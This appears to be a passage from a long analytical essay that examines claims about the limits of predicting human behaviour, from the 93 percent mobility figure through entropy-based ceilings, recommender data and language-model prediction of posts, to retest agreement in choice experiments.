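Song and colleagues found no significant difference in regularity between weekends and weekdays. They suggested that work schedules therefore do not impose the regularity, and that it might be "intrinsic to human activities". The weekend comparison is weak evidence for this, because people also sleep at home on Saturdays, and many have family commitments, religious services or football training at fixed times. The effects of these other routines cannot be distinguished from an inborn tendency using the paper's data. Song and colleagues also expected their result to help with epidemic modelling, town planning and traffic engineering, where it is useful to know roughly where people will be, whatever the reason.

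The university's press release stated the result more boldly than the paper. Its headline was "Human behavior is 93 percent predictable", and it quoted Barabási as saying that "spontaneous individuals are largely absent from the population". The release also included his careful definition of the number as the probability of foreseeing someone's whereabouts in the next hour based on their previous trajectory. A news story, reposted by KDnuggets as *Study Makes It Official* (2010), omitted that qualification and reported that Barabási could guess where readers would be at 3 p.m. the next day, with an average accuracy of 93 percent.

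That story is wrong because the 93 percent applies to a predictor who knows everything up to 2 p.m. tomorrow, not to one who has to guess today. It also presents an upper limit on accuracy as a result that someone achieved. The paper contains no forecasts of anyone's location and describes explicit predictions as "beyond our goals here". Barabási's own laboratory later presented the limit as an achieved result too, in *About the work*, which says that the team "could forecast a person's future location with 93 percent accuracy".

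Barabási's book *Bursts*, published the same year, extended the argument to human behaviour in general. *Physicists, Stamp Collectors, Human Mobility Forecasters* (Szántó and Szakadát, 2010), a review of the book by two sociologists, quotes its description of people as "apparently random yet deeply predictable" and its claim that the laws behind most human actions rival those of the natural sciences in predictive power. Barabási also compared society to a gas, whose pressure physicists can predict without following each molecule. That comparison may be reasonable, but the phone study gives it little support, because the 93 percent estimate is about individual people and is not evidence that anyone can foresee a revolt or a market crash.

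The statistician Andrew Gelman made a similar complaint in *Bursts* (2010), a review for *Physics Today*. He praised the book's account of the research but found little convincing evidence for its leap from people's locations to a general order in behaviour and history.

Among researchers, the 2010 study's lasting influence was its method. Lu, Wetter and colleagues applied it to 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire in *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility* and got a ceiling of 88 percent. Others have used the same calculation on car traffic, share prices, health records and the source addresses of cyberattacks. Xu and colleagues still treat the study as the foundation of the field in their 2025 review. However, *Multiscale entropy rate analysis of complex mobile agents* points out that the original result was established for only one dataset, made up mostly of city dwellers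 who used their phones regularly, and at a single resolution in space and time.

### Being somewhere and choosing something

Phone records of this kind are collected passively, so they show where people went during their ordinary lives, when no researcher was offering them anything. This makes them good evidence about routine and useful for finding a particular person at a given time, but much poorer evidence about choice.

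In many of the recorded hours, the person made no new decision about where to be, because they were asleep or their contract required them to be at work. A prisoner's location is almost perfectly predictable, but we can't learn from it where the prisoner would like to be. The study's own timetable was least accurate around lunch and at the end of the working day, when many people have some freedom to decide where to go. Travel also makes those hours harder to predict, so the lower accuracy does not measure free choice. Still, an average over all 168 hours of the week gives those hours little weight.

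The location records also don't show what else a person could have done. When people compare two answers from a language model, the developers know which answer was rejected. A phone company knows that a customer spent the evening near a certain tower, but not whether they turned down a concert to be there or had nowhere else to go. The N in Fano's formula doesn't supply this information, because it counts the places a person visited over three months. Most of those places were not serious options on any given evening, and the count leaves out a restaurant the person considered every week but never entered.

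Ana's phone would connect to the same tower every working day at noon. A predictor could be right about her location every time and still have 1.75 bits of uncertainty about her lunch, because the same canteen sells both the sandwich and the soup. Her phone record also wouldn't show whether a discount at a café across town would have drawn her away, which someone could find out only by offering her the discount.

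## Re-analyses of location records: why the ceiling moves and has been exceeded

Later researchers have criticized the 93 percent figure because predicting the next hour is too easy when people mostly stay where they are. They have also argued that the calculation is faulty, because real predictors have scored higher than ceilings calculated the same way. Both criticisms are largely right. But the most striking evidence of a faulty calculation, from neural networks that scored up to 27 percentage points above their ceilings, is the least reliable.

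### Most of the time, people stay where they are

In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard point out that hourly prediction combines predicting how long a person will stay with predicting where they will go next. Next-bin prediction is predicting where someone will be in the next time interval, or bin, which may well be where they already are. Next-place prediction is predicting which different place they will go to next, whenever they leave.

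Suppose Ana makes three moves a day: from home to the office, from the office to a supermarket, and home again. If we always predict that she will stay where she is, we will be wrong three times a day. With hourly bins, we will be right 21 times out of 24, or 87.5 percent of the time. With 15-minute bins we will be right 97 percent of the time, and with one-minute bins 99.8 percent, even though her moves are no easier to predict. Larger places have the same effect. If the office and the supermarket share a phone tower, the move between them does not appear in the record. Ikanovic and Mollgaard therefore conjecture that any ceiling on predicting the location in the next bin approaches 100 percent as the bins get shorter or the places get larger.

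They tested this on 604 participants in the Copenhagen Networks Study, which gave smartphones to about a thousand students. With hourly bins and map squares 1.7 kilometres wide, roughly the scale of the 2010 study, the stay-put rule was right 88.3 percent of the time, and the estimated ceiling was 95.5 percent. They conclude that almost all the predictability comes from people not moving. But a predictor that reached the ceiling would avoid about three fifths of the rule's mistakes.

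To isolate moves between places, Ikanovic and Mollgaard removed travel from the records, grouped the spots where a phone stayed still into places, and listed each stay once, however long it lasted. The ceiling estimate fell to 71.1 percent. A first-order Markov model, which predicts the place that has most often followed the current one, was right only 39.8 percent of the time. Participants who chose among more places tended to have lower ceilings (a correlation of −0.26), while the distance they travelled made no detectable difference.

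In *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016) got similar results for 454 participants in the same study, with a next-place ceiling of about 68 percent and a Markov score of about 40 percent. They grouped stops up to 50 metres apart into one place, while Ikanovic and Mollgaard used 5 metres, so the exact definition of a place seems to matter little. But both teams used the same estimator on the same group of students, so their agreement does not rule out an error in the estimator.

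Ikanovic and Mollgaard may have mixed up natural and base-2 logarithms, an error that was common in this field. Their formula for the entropy rate doesn't specify the base, so the formula alone doesn't show whether they did. For someone with 200 places, about the number that Cuttone and colleagues counted per participant in a year, the mix-up would raise a ceiling of 55 percent to 71 percent.

Measurement noise can also make people look less predictable than they are. When Cuttone and colleagues divided the map into 50-metre squares, the stay-put rule correctly predicted where someone would be in the next 15 minutes only about 70 percent of the time. That implies around 29 changes of square a day, yet these students averaged only 2.9 stops a day. Travel accounts for some of the difference. Much of the rest probably arose because position readings, typically accurate to about 20 metres, jumped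 across grid lines while the phones lay still. Knowing someone's habits would not help predict those jumps.

Despite the complaint about staying put, predicting where people will be in the next hour can be the right goal for the 2010 paper's intended uses, such as modelling epidemics. Predictability also has other sources. That study's weekly timetable reached about 70 percent without relying on people staying put, and it could also predict where they would be the following afternoon.

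A next-bin score is a poor measure of how well a predictor can tell where people will choose to go. If a predictor always correctly predicts when Ana will move, and predicts her destination correctly 40 percent of the time, its hourly score is 92.5 percent. Raising that 40 percent to 71 percent would make it much better at predicting her choices, but would raise its hourly score only to 96.4 percent.

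### New places and unreachable ones

Cuttone and colleagues found that the students in their study visited about 70 percent of their places only once, and that 20 to 25 percent of their moves were to places they had not visited before in the record. The share of first visits sets a limit on accuracy that doesn't depend on estimating entropy. A predictor that can predict only places from a person's own past will miss every first visit, so it cannot be right about more than 75 to 80 percent of these students' moves.

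The limit does not apply to a predictor that has information beyond the person's own records. If a restaurant opens beside the campus and half the students try it in the first week, someone who can see their records might correctly guess that another student will go too.

It is also hard to predict when a first visit will happen. Cuttone and colleagues report a best accuracy of 41 percent. This figure presumably measures how well the model picked out the first visits. It can't be the share of all answers that were correct, because always answering "somewhere familiar" would be right at least 75 percent of the time.

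*A Refined Limit on the Predictability of Human Mobility* (Smith, Wieser and colleagues, 2014) lowered the ceiling by reducing the number of options in Fano's formula. The usual calculation assumes that when a guess is wrong, the person could be at any other place in their record, even though nobody can get from the office to a distant beach in five minutes. Smith and colleagues counted how many different places had ever come directly after each place in a person's record, and used the largest count as the number of options.

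Shortening the list of places lowers the ceiling more when entropy is higher. Cutting the list from 200 places to 20 lowers the ceiling from 94 to 91 percent at 0.8 bits of entropy, and from 72 to 53 percent at 3 bits.

Smith and colleagues applied their method to GPS tracks from 42 people in GeoLife, a dataset collected mainly in Beijing, and counted only the time people spent travelling. With squares of roughly 100 by 100 metres, the ceiling fell by 11 to 24 percentage points, depending on the length of the time bins. It fell from 86 to 75 percent for five-minute bins and from 68 to 45 percent for hourly bins, though only 24 people had enough data for the hourly figure. With squares of 2.5 square kilometres and hourly bins, close to the scale of the 2010 study, the ceiling fell from 81 to 74 percent.

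These lower ceilings are not guaranteed to hold, because they are based only on the moves a person has already made. Someone who has gone from the office to twenty different places may go to a twenty-first next week. Using the largest count for every location leaves some margin, but the many first visits in the Danish data suggest that the margin could be too small. The refinement also does not correct errors in the entropy estimate. If those errors have already made the ceiling too low, a shorter list of options lowers it further.

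### Simple predictors that beat the ceiling

Lu and colleagues may have been the first to report predictions above their own ceiling. They estimated a ceiling of 88 percent for phone users in Côte d'Ivoire, but their Markov models were right 87 percent of the time for records they classed as stationary and 95 percent for the others. *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the average for the simplest of these models as 91 percent.

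A score above the limit indicates that the limit is wrong or the comparison is unfair. Lu and colleagues nevertheless saw their results as good news, and described the limit as "an approachable target".

A short record can make the estimated ceiling too low even when the person is extremely regular. According to Cuttone and colleagues, the task in Côte d'Ivoire was to predict the last location of each day, and the records covered about five months. A man might sleep at home on 149 of 150 nights and spend the 75th night in another town. For his record, the average of Λ, the match length in the Lempel-Ziv estimator, is 29.1. The estimated entropy rate is therefore log₂(150)/29.1 = 0.25 bits, and with two towns Fano's equation gives a ceiling of 95.9 percent. Yet a rule that always predicts the previous night's town is wrong only twice in 149 predictions, so it scores 98.7 percent.

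As with Ben's alternating lunches, the record is too short for the estimate to reflect how regular the man is. This can happen without a hidden pattern or a sophisticated model, so the estimator's slow convergence is a plausible explanation for the results from Côte d'Ivoire.

The models did best on the non-stationary records, which may point to a further problem. If Lu and colleagues use "stationary" in the statistical sense, the estimator has no guarantee for those records. Kulkarni and colleagues take the word to mean that people stay still, and find the result contradictory because people who move around should be harder to predict.

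The taxi study by Han and colleagues is stronger evidence because they tried to correct the estimate before comparing it with a real predictor. They had more than 70 million trips from a Shanghai taxi company, each recorded as a series of about 35 road segments from a map of 60,200. A standard Lempel-Ziv compressor needed 15.94 bits per segment, barely less than the 16 bits needed to number the segments, so it had found almost no repetition in the trips.

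They then relabelled each segment by its popularity among the exits from the previous junction. This reduced the number of options to six without losing information, since anyone with the map can recover the route. The compressed length fell to between 1.12 and 1.15 bits, which gave ceilings of about 82 percent. Because the trips were short, they joined trips of the same length into long sequences, and the ceiling rose to 85.3 percent. But a recurrent neural network, a model that keeps a running summary of its earlier inputs, had already reached 87.8 percent accuracy on the same data.

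With so few options, the network could reach 87.8 percent accuracy only if the entropy was at most about 0.85 bits, so the estimate of 1.12 bits was at least 30 percent too high. The compressor worked on sequences averaging 50,000 labels, equivalent to about 1,400 trips, while the network could learn from millions. A correct ceiling would still have held, because it applies even to an ideal predictor that uses the true probabilities, and extra training data only helps a real model get closer to them.

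Such errors can lead developers to stop work too early. The 2025 review by Xu and colleagues recommends comparing the best existing algorithm with the ceiling to decide whether further work is worthwhile. By that test, a developer whose taxi model was right 82 percent of the time would have seen no room for improvement, although accuracy could still have risen by almost six percentage points.

### Neural networks on three datasets

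Kulkarni and colleagues report much larger excesses. They tested seven kinds of model on next-place prediction in three datasets, with the following results in percent.

| Dataset | People | Ceiling estimate | Two-step Markov model | Hidden Markov model | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivaMov, Lyon | 100 | 50 | 47 | 60 | 76 |
| NMDC, Lake Geneva | 191 | 65 | 70 | 66 | 78 |
| GeoLife, Beijing | 182 | 43 | 40 | 43 | 70 |

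The two-step Markov model predicts the next place from only the last two. In the hidden Markov model, an unobserved state, such as being on holiday, influences where people go. The best network on all three datasets was a recurrent highway network, a design that can retain information over many steps.

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the excess to long-range dependence, meaning that places visited long ago still help to predict the next one. They argue that neural networks can use this dependence, while the entropy estimate doesn't capture it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two-step Markov model, which uses only the last two places, also exceeded the ceiling in the Lake Geneva data.

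The ceilings and the scores also describe different things, which is a more basic problem. Kulkarni and colleagues calculated each ceiling "at the aggregate level", for the dataset as a whole, but measured accuracy for each person and then averaged it. This is like calculating how well anyone could predict the lunches of all the canteen's customers mixed together, then comparing that limit with a score for predicting Ana's lunches from her own record.

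The entropies look far too high to describe individuals. The value for GeoLife is 7.77 bits, equivalent to a random choice among 218 equally likely places. A typical person's next move is very likely more predictable than that, given everything they have done before.

The number of options is also pooled. The GeoLife calculation uses 3,892 places, many more than most individuals are likely to visit, and this raises the ceiling. Pooling therefore both raises and lowers the ceiling, and the published figures aren't enough to work out what individuals' ceilings would have been. A smaller discrepancy is that the entropy and number of places listed for Lake Geneva give a ceiling of 63 percent, not 65.

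The networks may well have exceeded the limits that the standard method would give for individual people, but the table can't show whether they did. A fair test would compare the networks' accuracy on each person's moves with a ceiling calculated from that person's own record.

### Does the method assume that people have no memory?

Kulkarni and colleagues also object that the whole method assumes human movement is Markovian, meaning that the next place depends only on the current one or a fixed number of recent ones. An earlier version of their work, *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2018), attributes this assumption to Fano's inequality itself.

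This is a mistake. Fano's inequality holds however the choice comes about, even if it depends on the person's entire history. The standard proof that the entropy estimate converges covers many non-Markovian processes, provided they are stationary and ergodic and meet a further technical condition. Kulkarni and colleagues cite that proof in their 2019 paper.

Their suspicion that long memory distorts the estimate in practice is better founded. Suppose someone makes three moves a day and the entropy rate is 3 bits per move. After two years the record contains about 2,190 moves, and the longest repeated stretches will typically be log₂(2,190)/3, or between three and four moves. The estimator therefore uses little more than a day of past movements. If the person visits their parents every sixth weekend, it will treat much of that regularity as randomness. Long-range dependence is therefore one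 reason the estimate converges slowly, not a separate flaw in the theory.

It is less clear how much long-range dependence there is in people's movements. Kulkarni and colleagues measured the mutual information between pairs of places increasingly far apart in the record. It declined roughly as a power of that separation, much more slowly than in a simple Markov chain. But a caption in their paper describes the data as "stacked sequences", with one person's record following another's.

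Stacking people's records could produce slow decline even if nobody had a long memory. If one person lives in the north of Lyon and another in the south, a visit to a northern bakery makes another northern visit more likely a thousand steps later, because both visits belong to the same person. This would not improve predictions that already take into account whose record it is.

Kulkarni and colleagues also blame LZ78, a version of Lempel-Ziv compression that cuts a record into separate "words" and ignores links between them. They show that another version, LZ77, gives lower entropies because it can match any earlier stretch of the record. But the formula they print for the standard estimate also uses matches from anywhere in the earlier record, without cutting it into words. The criticism of LZ78 therefore doesn't apply to that formula, although the problem of slow convergence does.

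### What other people's records can add

A model might also beat a ceiling calculated from one person's record because it was trained on many people's records. When Ana starts a new job, her record contains nothing about the area around the new office, so the Lempel-Ziv estimator treats every first visit there as unpredictable. A model trained on her new colleagues' records might predict some of those visits, such as one to the café where most of her colleagues go after work.

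Knowing how people in general behave helps a model estimate Ana's probabilities, but it would not help an ideal predictor that already knew them. Knowing where her colleagues are this evening, however, can raise the true limit because it is new information about today. Smith and colleagues similarly note that other sources of information could take predictors past their refined limits.

This explanation can't account for the man with one night away, because a rule that uses only his own last location exceeds his ceiling. It could account for part of the neural networks' advantage if the networks learned from several people at once, but Kulkarni and colleagues' pooled ceilings make it impossible to tell how much.

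### Attempts at repair

Yu, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *An Information Theory Based Method for Quantifying the Predictability of Human Mobility*, account for the chance of visiting a new place. They report lower ceilings than earlier methods on simulated data and three real datasets, and slightly higher predictability when the predictor also has weather and temperature data. Modelling first visits fills a gap in earlier methods, but a lower ceiling is an improvement only if no predictor could exceed it. The cases from Shanghai and Côte d'Ivoire show that existing ceilings can be too low.

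*BER-PEF* (Xu et al., 2026) estimates the ideal predictor's error rate without using entropy. It turns a person's recent movements into a list of numbers, then uses statistical methods to measure how often similar lists are followed by different places. If two identical histories are followed by different places, no predictor that uses only those histories can be right about both.

One method of this kind, called nearest neighbours, predicts whatever happened after the most similar earlier history. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published a proof in 1967 that, with unlimited data, this rule makes at most twice as many mistakes as an ideal predictor. If the rule is wrong 60 percent of the time, an ideal predictor must be wrong at least 30 percent of the time, so the ceiling on accuracy is 70 percent.

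With limited data, however, the most similar earlier history may not be very similar. The rule then makes extra mistakes and the estimated ceiling comes out too low, as it does when the Lempel-Ziv method converges slowly. The estimate also depends on how much history the researchers include and how they summarise it, so a predictor that uses a longer history or a better summary could exceed the estimate without contradicting it.

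### What is left of the 93 percent

The claim that people's hourly whereabouts are highly predictable still holds, and it doesn't depend on an entropy estimate. For the Danish students, the stay-put rule was right 88 percent of the time at roughly the scale used in 2010, so the best possible accuracy for that task is at least about 88 percent. Nobody has shown that it is below 95 or even 98 percent. The 93 percent figure reasonably describes the regularity of phone users' locations as measured by one method, but it isn't a proven upper limit.

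The Markov models show that the best possible accuracy for next-place prediction is at least 40 percent. Based on the count of first visits, a predictor restricted to places the student has already visited can be right at most 75 to 80 percent of the time. The ceiling estimates of 68 and 71 percent fall between these bounds, but a better model might exceed them. Even the firmer limit of 75 to 80 percent would not apply to a predictor that could read the student's calendar.

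## Records of online choices: shopping, viewing and posting

Records of what people buy, watch and post are closer to what an AI assistant would need to predict than phone locations are. Researchers have also applied the entropy method to these records, which present two extra difficulties. An online catalogue has no natural number of options to put into Fano's formula, and the shop or platform influences the choices it records.

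### Websites as places

The ceilings closest to 93 percent come from treating website visits like visits to places. *Non-Markovian Character in Human Mobility* (Zhao, Cai and Lu, 2014) compared the websites that 8,929 people visited on their phones with the phone towers they connected to. The average ceiling was 94 percent for websites and 97 percent for towers. The paper's formulas mix natural and base-2 logarithms, and if they used the same base throughout, the averages would probably be about 91 and 95 percent.

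People linger on websites as they do in offices, and this raises the ceiling on predictability in the same way. The 2025 review by Xu and colleagues describes a study of 2,148 German web users by Kulshrestha and colleagues. The ceilings were between 80 and 90 percent when the researchers recorded the site on which a person spent the most time in each time window. They fell to between 60 and 80 percent when the researchers listed visits in order and ignored their length. Grouping pages by website or category raised the ceilings again, just as larger map squares do for locations.

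The review also covers the online game Pardus, where the ceiling was close to 90 percent for players' movements but around 80 percent for their trading, fighting and social actions. Neither result is much help in predicting what someone will buy, just as knowing that Ana is in the canteen doesn't tell us what she will have for lunch.

### How many things could someone buy?

*Predictability limits in session-based next item recommendation* (Järv, 2019) applies the method to the next item a person selects within a browsing session. A session of ten clicks is far too short for the Lempel-Ziv estimator, so any such estimate has to combine many sessions. If the visitors are anonymous, those sessions belong to different people, and the resulting ceiling on predictability describes the shop's traffic better than it describes any one customer.

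The number of options is a harder problem. For locations, researchers can count the places a person has visited, which the 2025 review puts in the hundreds. A large shop may sell hundreds of millions of items, and customers keep buying things they have never bought before. Counting someone's past purchases therefore gives too low a number, but almost everything in the full catalogue is something the person would never consider.

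Suppose a customer always picks at random, with equal probability, from the same 32 items. The entropy is 5 bits, and nobody can expect to predict the next purchase correctly more than one time in 32, or about 3 percent. Fano's equation gives different ceilings for this customer depending on what we count as an option.

| Options counted | Number | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Items the customer really chooses among | 32 | 3% |
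| A shortlist | 100 | 39% |
| One department | 10,000 | 69% |
| A large catalogue | 1 million | 79% |
| A very large marketplace | 100 million | 84% |

All five ceilings are valid, since the true accuracy exceeds none of them, but the last is useless because it allows for a customer who buys one favourite item 84 percent of the time and otherwise chooses among all the other items in the marketplace with equal probability, which nobody does. With phone towers, the choice of number mattered much less because the entropies were below 1 bit.

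In *Quantifying predictability of sequential recommendation via logical constraints* (2023), Xu, Yu and colleagues tried to find a sensible number of options to assume for each choice. They learned from past behaviour which items go together, then counted only items with a plausible connection to what the customer had already chosen. They extended this method with ten recommendation algorithms. According to the 2025 review, they used an algorithm to produce longer and longer lists of suggestions, and took the length at which its hit rate stopped rising as the number of options.

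This gives more believable ceilings, but they are no longer guaranteed to hold. If the hit rate levels off at 90 percent with a list of 200 items, one purchase in ten still comes from outside the list, and Fano's formula with 200 options doesn't account for those purchases. The ceiling also depends on the algorithms used to set it, so a better recommender could change a limit that was supposed to hold for every recommender.

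Another approach is to count a prediction as correct if the chosen item is anywhere among the top N suggestions, since shops usually display several at once. According to the review, Xu and colleagues built this rule into the Fano calculation because the usual version often gave ceilings above 50 percent even for highly random sequences. The new ceilings are lower and fit the data better, although including the chosen item in a list of N is easier than naming it in a single guess.

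### Ranking datasets without counting options

Xu, Ding and Li avoid counting the options by using their lower bound, 2^−S. They tested it on simulated shoppers whose choices could be predicted with the same maximum accuracy as the catalogue grew. The Fano estimates rose far above that maximum, while the lower bound hardly changed and stayed somewhat below it, as a lower bound should.

They then trained 18 recommenders on eleven real datasets, including music playlists, groceries, film ratings and school mathematics exercises, to find the best achievable score on each. In nine of the datasets, the best model's first guess at the next item was right less than 10 percent of the time, and in three of those it was never right. Xu, Ding and Li therefore mainly tested whether the next item was among the top 20 suggestions, as Järv had done. The best hit rates ranged from 2 percent for web bookmarks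 to 73 percent for a set of algebra exercises.

The new estimate ranked the datasets much as these hit rates did, with a rank correlation of 0.914 (1 would be perfect agreement). The Fano ceiling, calculated with the full catalogue, had a correlation of 0.864. With only eleven datasets, moving one by three places could produce a difference of that size, so this is weak evidence that the new estimate ranks better. The results do show that a calculation that takes little compute can indicate which datasets will be difficult before anyone trains a model.

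We can learn little from the ranking about how much accuracy is attainable. The theorem gives a minimum for a single guess, but the test allowed twenty. The calculation also replaces Shannon's entropy with sample entropy, which measures how often two matching stretches of a record still match one item later. For Ana's lunches, this substitution would give a limit of 34 percent, but her true limit is 50 percent.

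People who mostly chose popular items were easier to predict, as were people with longer records. Xu, Ding and Li found that adding training data from highly predictable users improved recommendations for a separate, fixed group of users more than adding the same amount of data from randomly chosen or unpredictable users. A developer might reasonably select data this way to save money, but the selected users would tend to have mainstream tastes, and people with the most unusual tastes would contribute the least to the training data.

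### Predicting a person from their friends

Writing a post is also a choice, but much less constrained than picking a film. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, studied nearly 31 million posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most often. They joined each person's posts into one long text and used the Lempel-Ziv estimator to measure the uncertainty about the next word.

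Given a person's own earlier posts, the average entropy was about 6.6 bits per word, equivalent to an even choice among 97 words. Users had vocabularies of around 5,000 words, and Fano's equation gave an average ceiling of 53 percent on prediction accuracy. The catalogue problem applies here too, because the lower bound 2^−S allows the best possible accuracy to be as low as 1 percent for the same entropy.

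Bagrow and colleagues then replaced the person's own posts with those of their contacts. With eight or nine contacts, the ceiling was as high as with the person's own posts. When they extrapolated to a large number of contacts, the ceiling was 61 percent, or 64 percent if the predictor also had the person's own posts. They concluded that contacts' posts alone provide 95 percent of the attainable accuracy, so a platform could in principle profile someone who had deleted their account or never joined.

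Much of that 95 percent comes from ordinary English and shared news. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced friends' posts with those of strangers, or with random posts from the same hours, the ceiling on predictive accuracy still reached 51 percent. Friends' posts raise it to 61 percent, and adding the person's own posts raises it to 64. By that measure, friends still supply about three quarters of the information specific to the person.

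The comparison between one person's record and many friends' records is also flawed, because the estimator searches every friend's posts for the longest match, but the logarithm in its formula uses the average length of one friend's record instead of the combined length. Fifteen records offer about fifteen times as many places for a match to occur by chance. If each contains 22,000 words, roughly the average here, and all fifteen friends are equally informative, the formula understates the entropy by about a fifth. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, that error would raise the estimated ceiling on predictability from 47 percent to 60 percent. The claim that nine friends are as informative as the person's own record may therefore not hold. The comparison between friends and strangers still holds, because both calculations have the same flaw.

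The privacy conclusion also depends on knowing a person's contacts, which Bagrow and colleagues identified from that person's own posts. Someone who had never joined would have no posts, so a platform would have to find their contacts some other way, such as through friends' address books. The researchers also point out that a person's departure could change what their friends write.

### Language models try the same task

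Remeli, Hardt and Williamson (2024) studied the same question in *Limits to Predicting Online Speech Using Large Language Models* by testing language models instead of estimating entropy. They had four models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, predict 250 posts by each of 5,102 Twitter users. The models received either no context or 250 earlier posts by the user, by the user's 15 most-mentioned contacts or by strangers.

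In every model, the user's own posts helped most, followed by the contacts' posts and then the strangers'. Without context, the average penalty was between 1.5 and 2 bits per character. With the user's own posts, the largest model's average penalty fell to 1.12 bits per character. At about six characters per word, counting the space, this is 6.7 bits per word, close to the 6.6 bits that Bagrow and colleagues estimated by a different method.

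Some of the improvement came from learning which accounts and hashtags a user tends to mention. Removing account mentions and hashtags from the posts reduced the benefit of the user's own posts by about 7 percent in the largest model, and the benefit of strangers' posts by about 20 percent. Remeli and colleagues also trained a smaller model directly on each kind of post, and the kinds ranked in the same order of benefit. Adding contacts' posts to the user's own brought no significant gain, which suggests that the contacts' posts contained little information that the user's own posts lacked.

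Remeli and colleagues found that a person's own posts are clearly more informative than an equal amount of text from friends. They also consider it unlikely that friends' posts can match a person's own, but their experiment doesn't establish this. It used 250 posts from up to fifteen contacts, or about 17 posts each, while Bagrow and colleagues used up to 3,200 posts from every contact. It is still unclear whether tens of thousands of friends' posts could make up for the absence of a person's own.

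Remeli and colleagues also conclude that their findings do not support fears that language models have made individual expression predictable. That is reasonable for the models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, but a model's penalty is only an upper bound on the entropy. For example, posts by Nigerian users received noticeably higher penalties than posts by users in the United States, Britain, Canada or India, and they suggest that the models handled Nigerian dialects of English poorly. If so, the higher penalties would reflect the models' training, and Nigerians might be no harder to predict than anyone else.

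Predicting how someone will respond to a particular message might be a more useful task for an assistant. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, by Schwager, Münker and colleagues, tests this. Models with about 8 billion parameters predict how a given user would comment on a given post in English, German or Luxembourgish, and the researchers compare each prediction with the user's actual comment. Unlike a long string of someone's posts, this setup at least specifies what the person was responding to.

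### Choosing from what the system shows

People can only choose from what they see, and recommender systems select much of what they see online. Some of the regularity in records of their choices therefore comes from the recommender systems.

Suppose Ana likes comedies and dramas equally and picks at random from the films on her screen. If her streaming service shows equal numbers of each, the genre of her next film has an entropy of 1 bit, and the best possible accuracy is 50 percent. Now suppose the first film she watches happens to be a comedy, and the service responds by showing her nine comedies for every drama. Her taste has not changed, but nine tenths of the films she watches are now comedies, so the entropy falls to 0.47 bits and guessing "comedy" is right 90 percent of the time.

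A researcher who sees only this viewer's history would correctly conclude that her next film is easy to predict, but would be wrong to infer that she prefers comedies. In the Bradley-Terry model, choosing the comedy nine times out of ten when offered one comedy and one drama implies a score difference of 2.2, but her true difference is zero. If the service changed its recommendations, the ceiling on predictability calculated from her history would no longer apply.

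Xu, Ding and Li's experiments used only the user, the item and the time, so they can't separate what users liked from what they were shown. The problem is clearest in the two datasets of mathematics exercises, which were by far the easiest to predict. The first guess was right 41 and 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the next most predictable dataset. Pupils probably have little say in which exercise comes next, so these scores may mostly reflect the order of the curriculum.

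Social media data have the same weakness. *Examining the Role of Relationship Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) analysed about 665,000 public posts and comments from a single day on Facebook, leaving out advertisements, group posts and reshared posts. These exclusions make the sample cleaner, but a person who never commented on a friend's post may not have seen it.

A recommender can also score well by showing people things they have already found. *Session-based Item Recommendation in E-Commerce* (2017) reports that many successful recommendations in an online shop's records were reminders of items the customer had already viewed or bought. A field test in another kind of shop found that reminders helped the business. But if Ana looked at a jacket yesterday and buys it today after seeing it on the front page, her purchase doesn't show that the shop learned anything new about her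 taste, since she might have gone back for the jacket anyway.

Better records would solve part of the problem. If the streaming service stored every screen it showed Ana, an analyst could see that she picks comedies only in proportion to how often they appear. Showing some films at random would help more, because the service could then compare her choices across screens that did not depend on her past choices. No analysis can reveal how she feels about a genre the service never shows her. A service might also profit from making its users easier to predict, a question for the steering experiments.

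### What a purchase or a post reveals about wants

A purchase is evidence that someone preferred an item, at its price, to the alternatives they noticed, but it may have been a gift or the only size in stock. A missing purchase is even more ambiguous, because most shop records don't distinguish items the customer rejected from items they never saw. Ratings come closer to showing how much a person liked something, although people don't always give the same film the same rating twice.

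Long records can still reveal a lot about a person's interests. If Ana keeps buying books about sailing from several shops over many years, no single recommender is likely to be responsible. A search is also better evidence of interest than a click on the first suggestion, because the person had to think of the item without being shown it. An assistant could learn from such records that Ana is interested in sailing, even if it almost never guesses which book she will buy next.

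The same holds for what people write. At 6.6 bits per word, a 20-word post contains about 132 bits of uncertainty, while the answer to a yes-or-no question about the writer's views contains at most one. The penalty also counts a different wording as an error even when the meaning is the same. Remeli and colleagues cite studies that inferred users' gender, location and political leaning from their posts. A model that mispredicts most of the words in someone's next post may therefore still correctly infer which party they support.

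## Repeated-choice experiments, and how close models come

The limits that researchers calculate from phone, shopping and social media data all depend on an estimate of entropy, which can be wrong by a large and unknown amount. A psychologist can avoid that estimate by asking the same person the same question twice. If the answers often differ, nobody who knew only the person and the question could reliably predict both. This method doesn't require a long record of someone's behavior or a list of every place or product they might choose. But it does require an experiment, which usually involves small gambles or survey questions instead of choices from ordinary life.

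### From retest agreement to best possible accuracy

Retest agreement is how often people repeat their answer when a question comes back. Suppose the canteen offers only a sandwich and soup, and Ana takes the sandwich with probability p. If she faces this choice twice, and the two choices are independent, she makes the same one both times with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)².

An ideal predictor names the likelier dish and is right with probability P, the larger of p and 1 − p. Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged, so a = P² + (1 − P)² as well. Solving for P gives

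P = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If Ana takes the sandwich 80 percent of the time, her retest agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and putting 0.68 into the formula gives back 80 percent.

An experiment with many questions yields only an average agreement, and Ana may be surer about some questions than about others. The formula's graph bends downward, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the best possible accuracies is at most the value that the formula gives for the average agreement. It can be lower, but never lower than the agreement itself. A predictor who simply repeats Ana's first answer is right about her second with probability a, and an ideal predictor does at least as well. (In symbols, P − a = (1 − P)(2P − 1), which is never negative because P is at least ½.) So

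a ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

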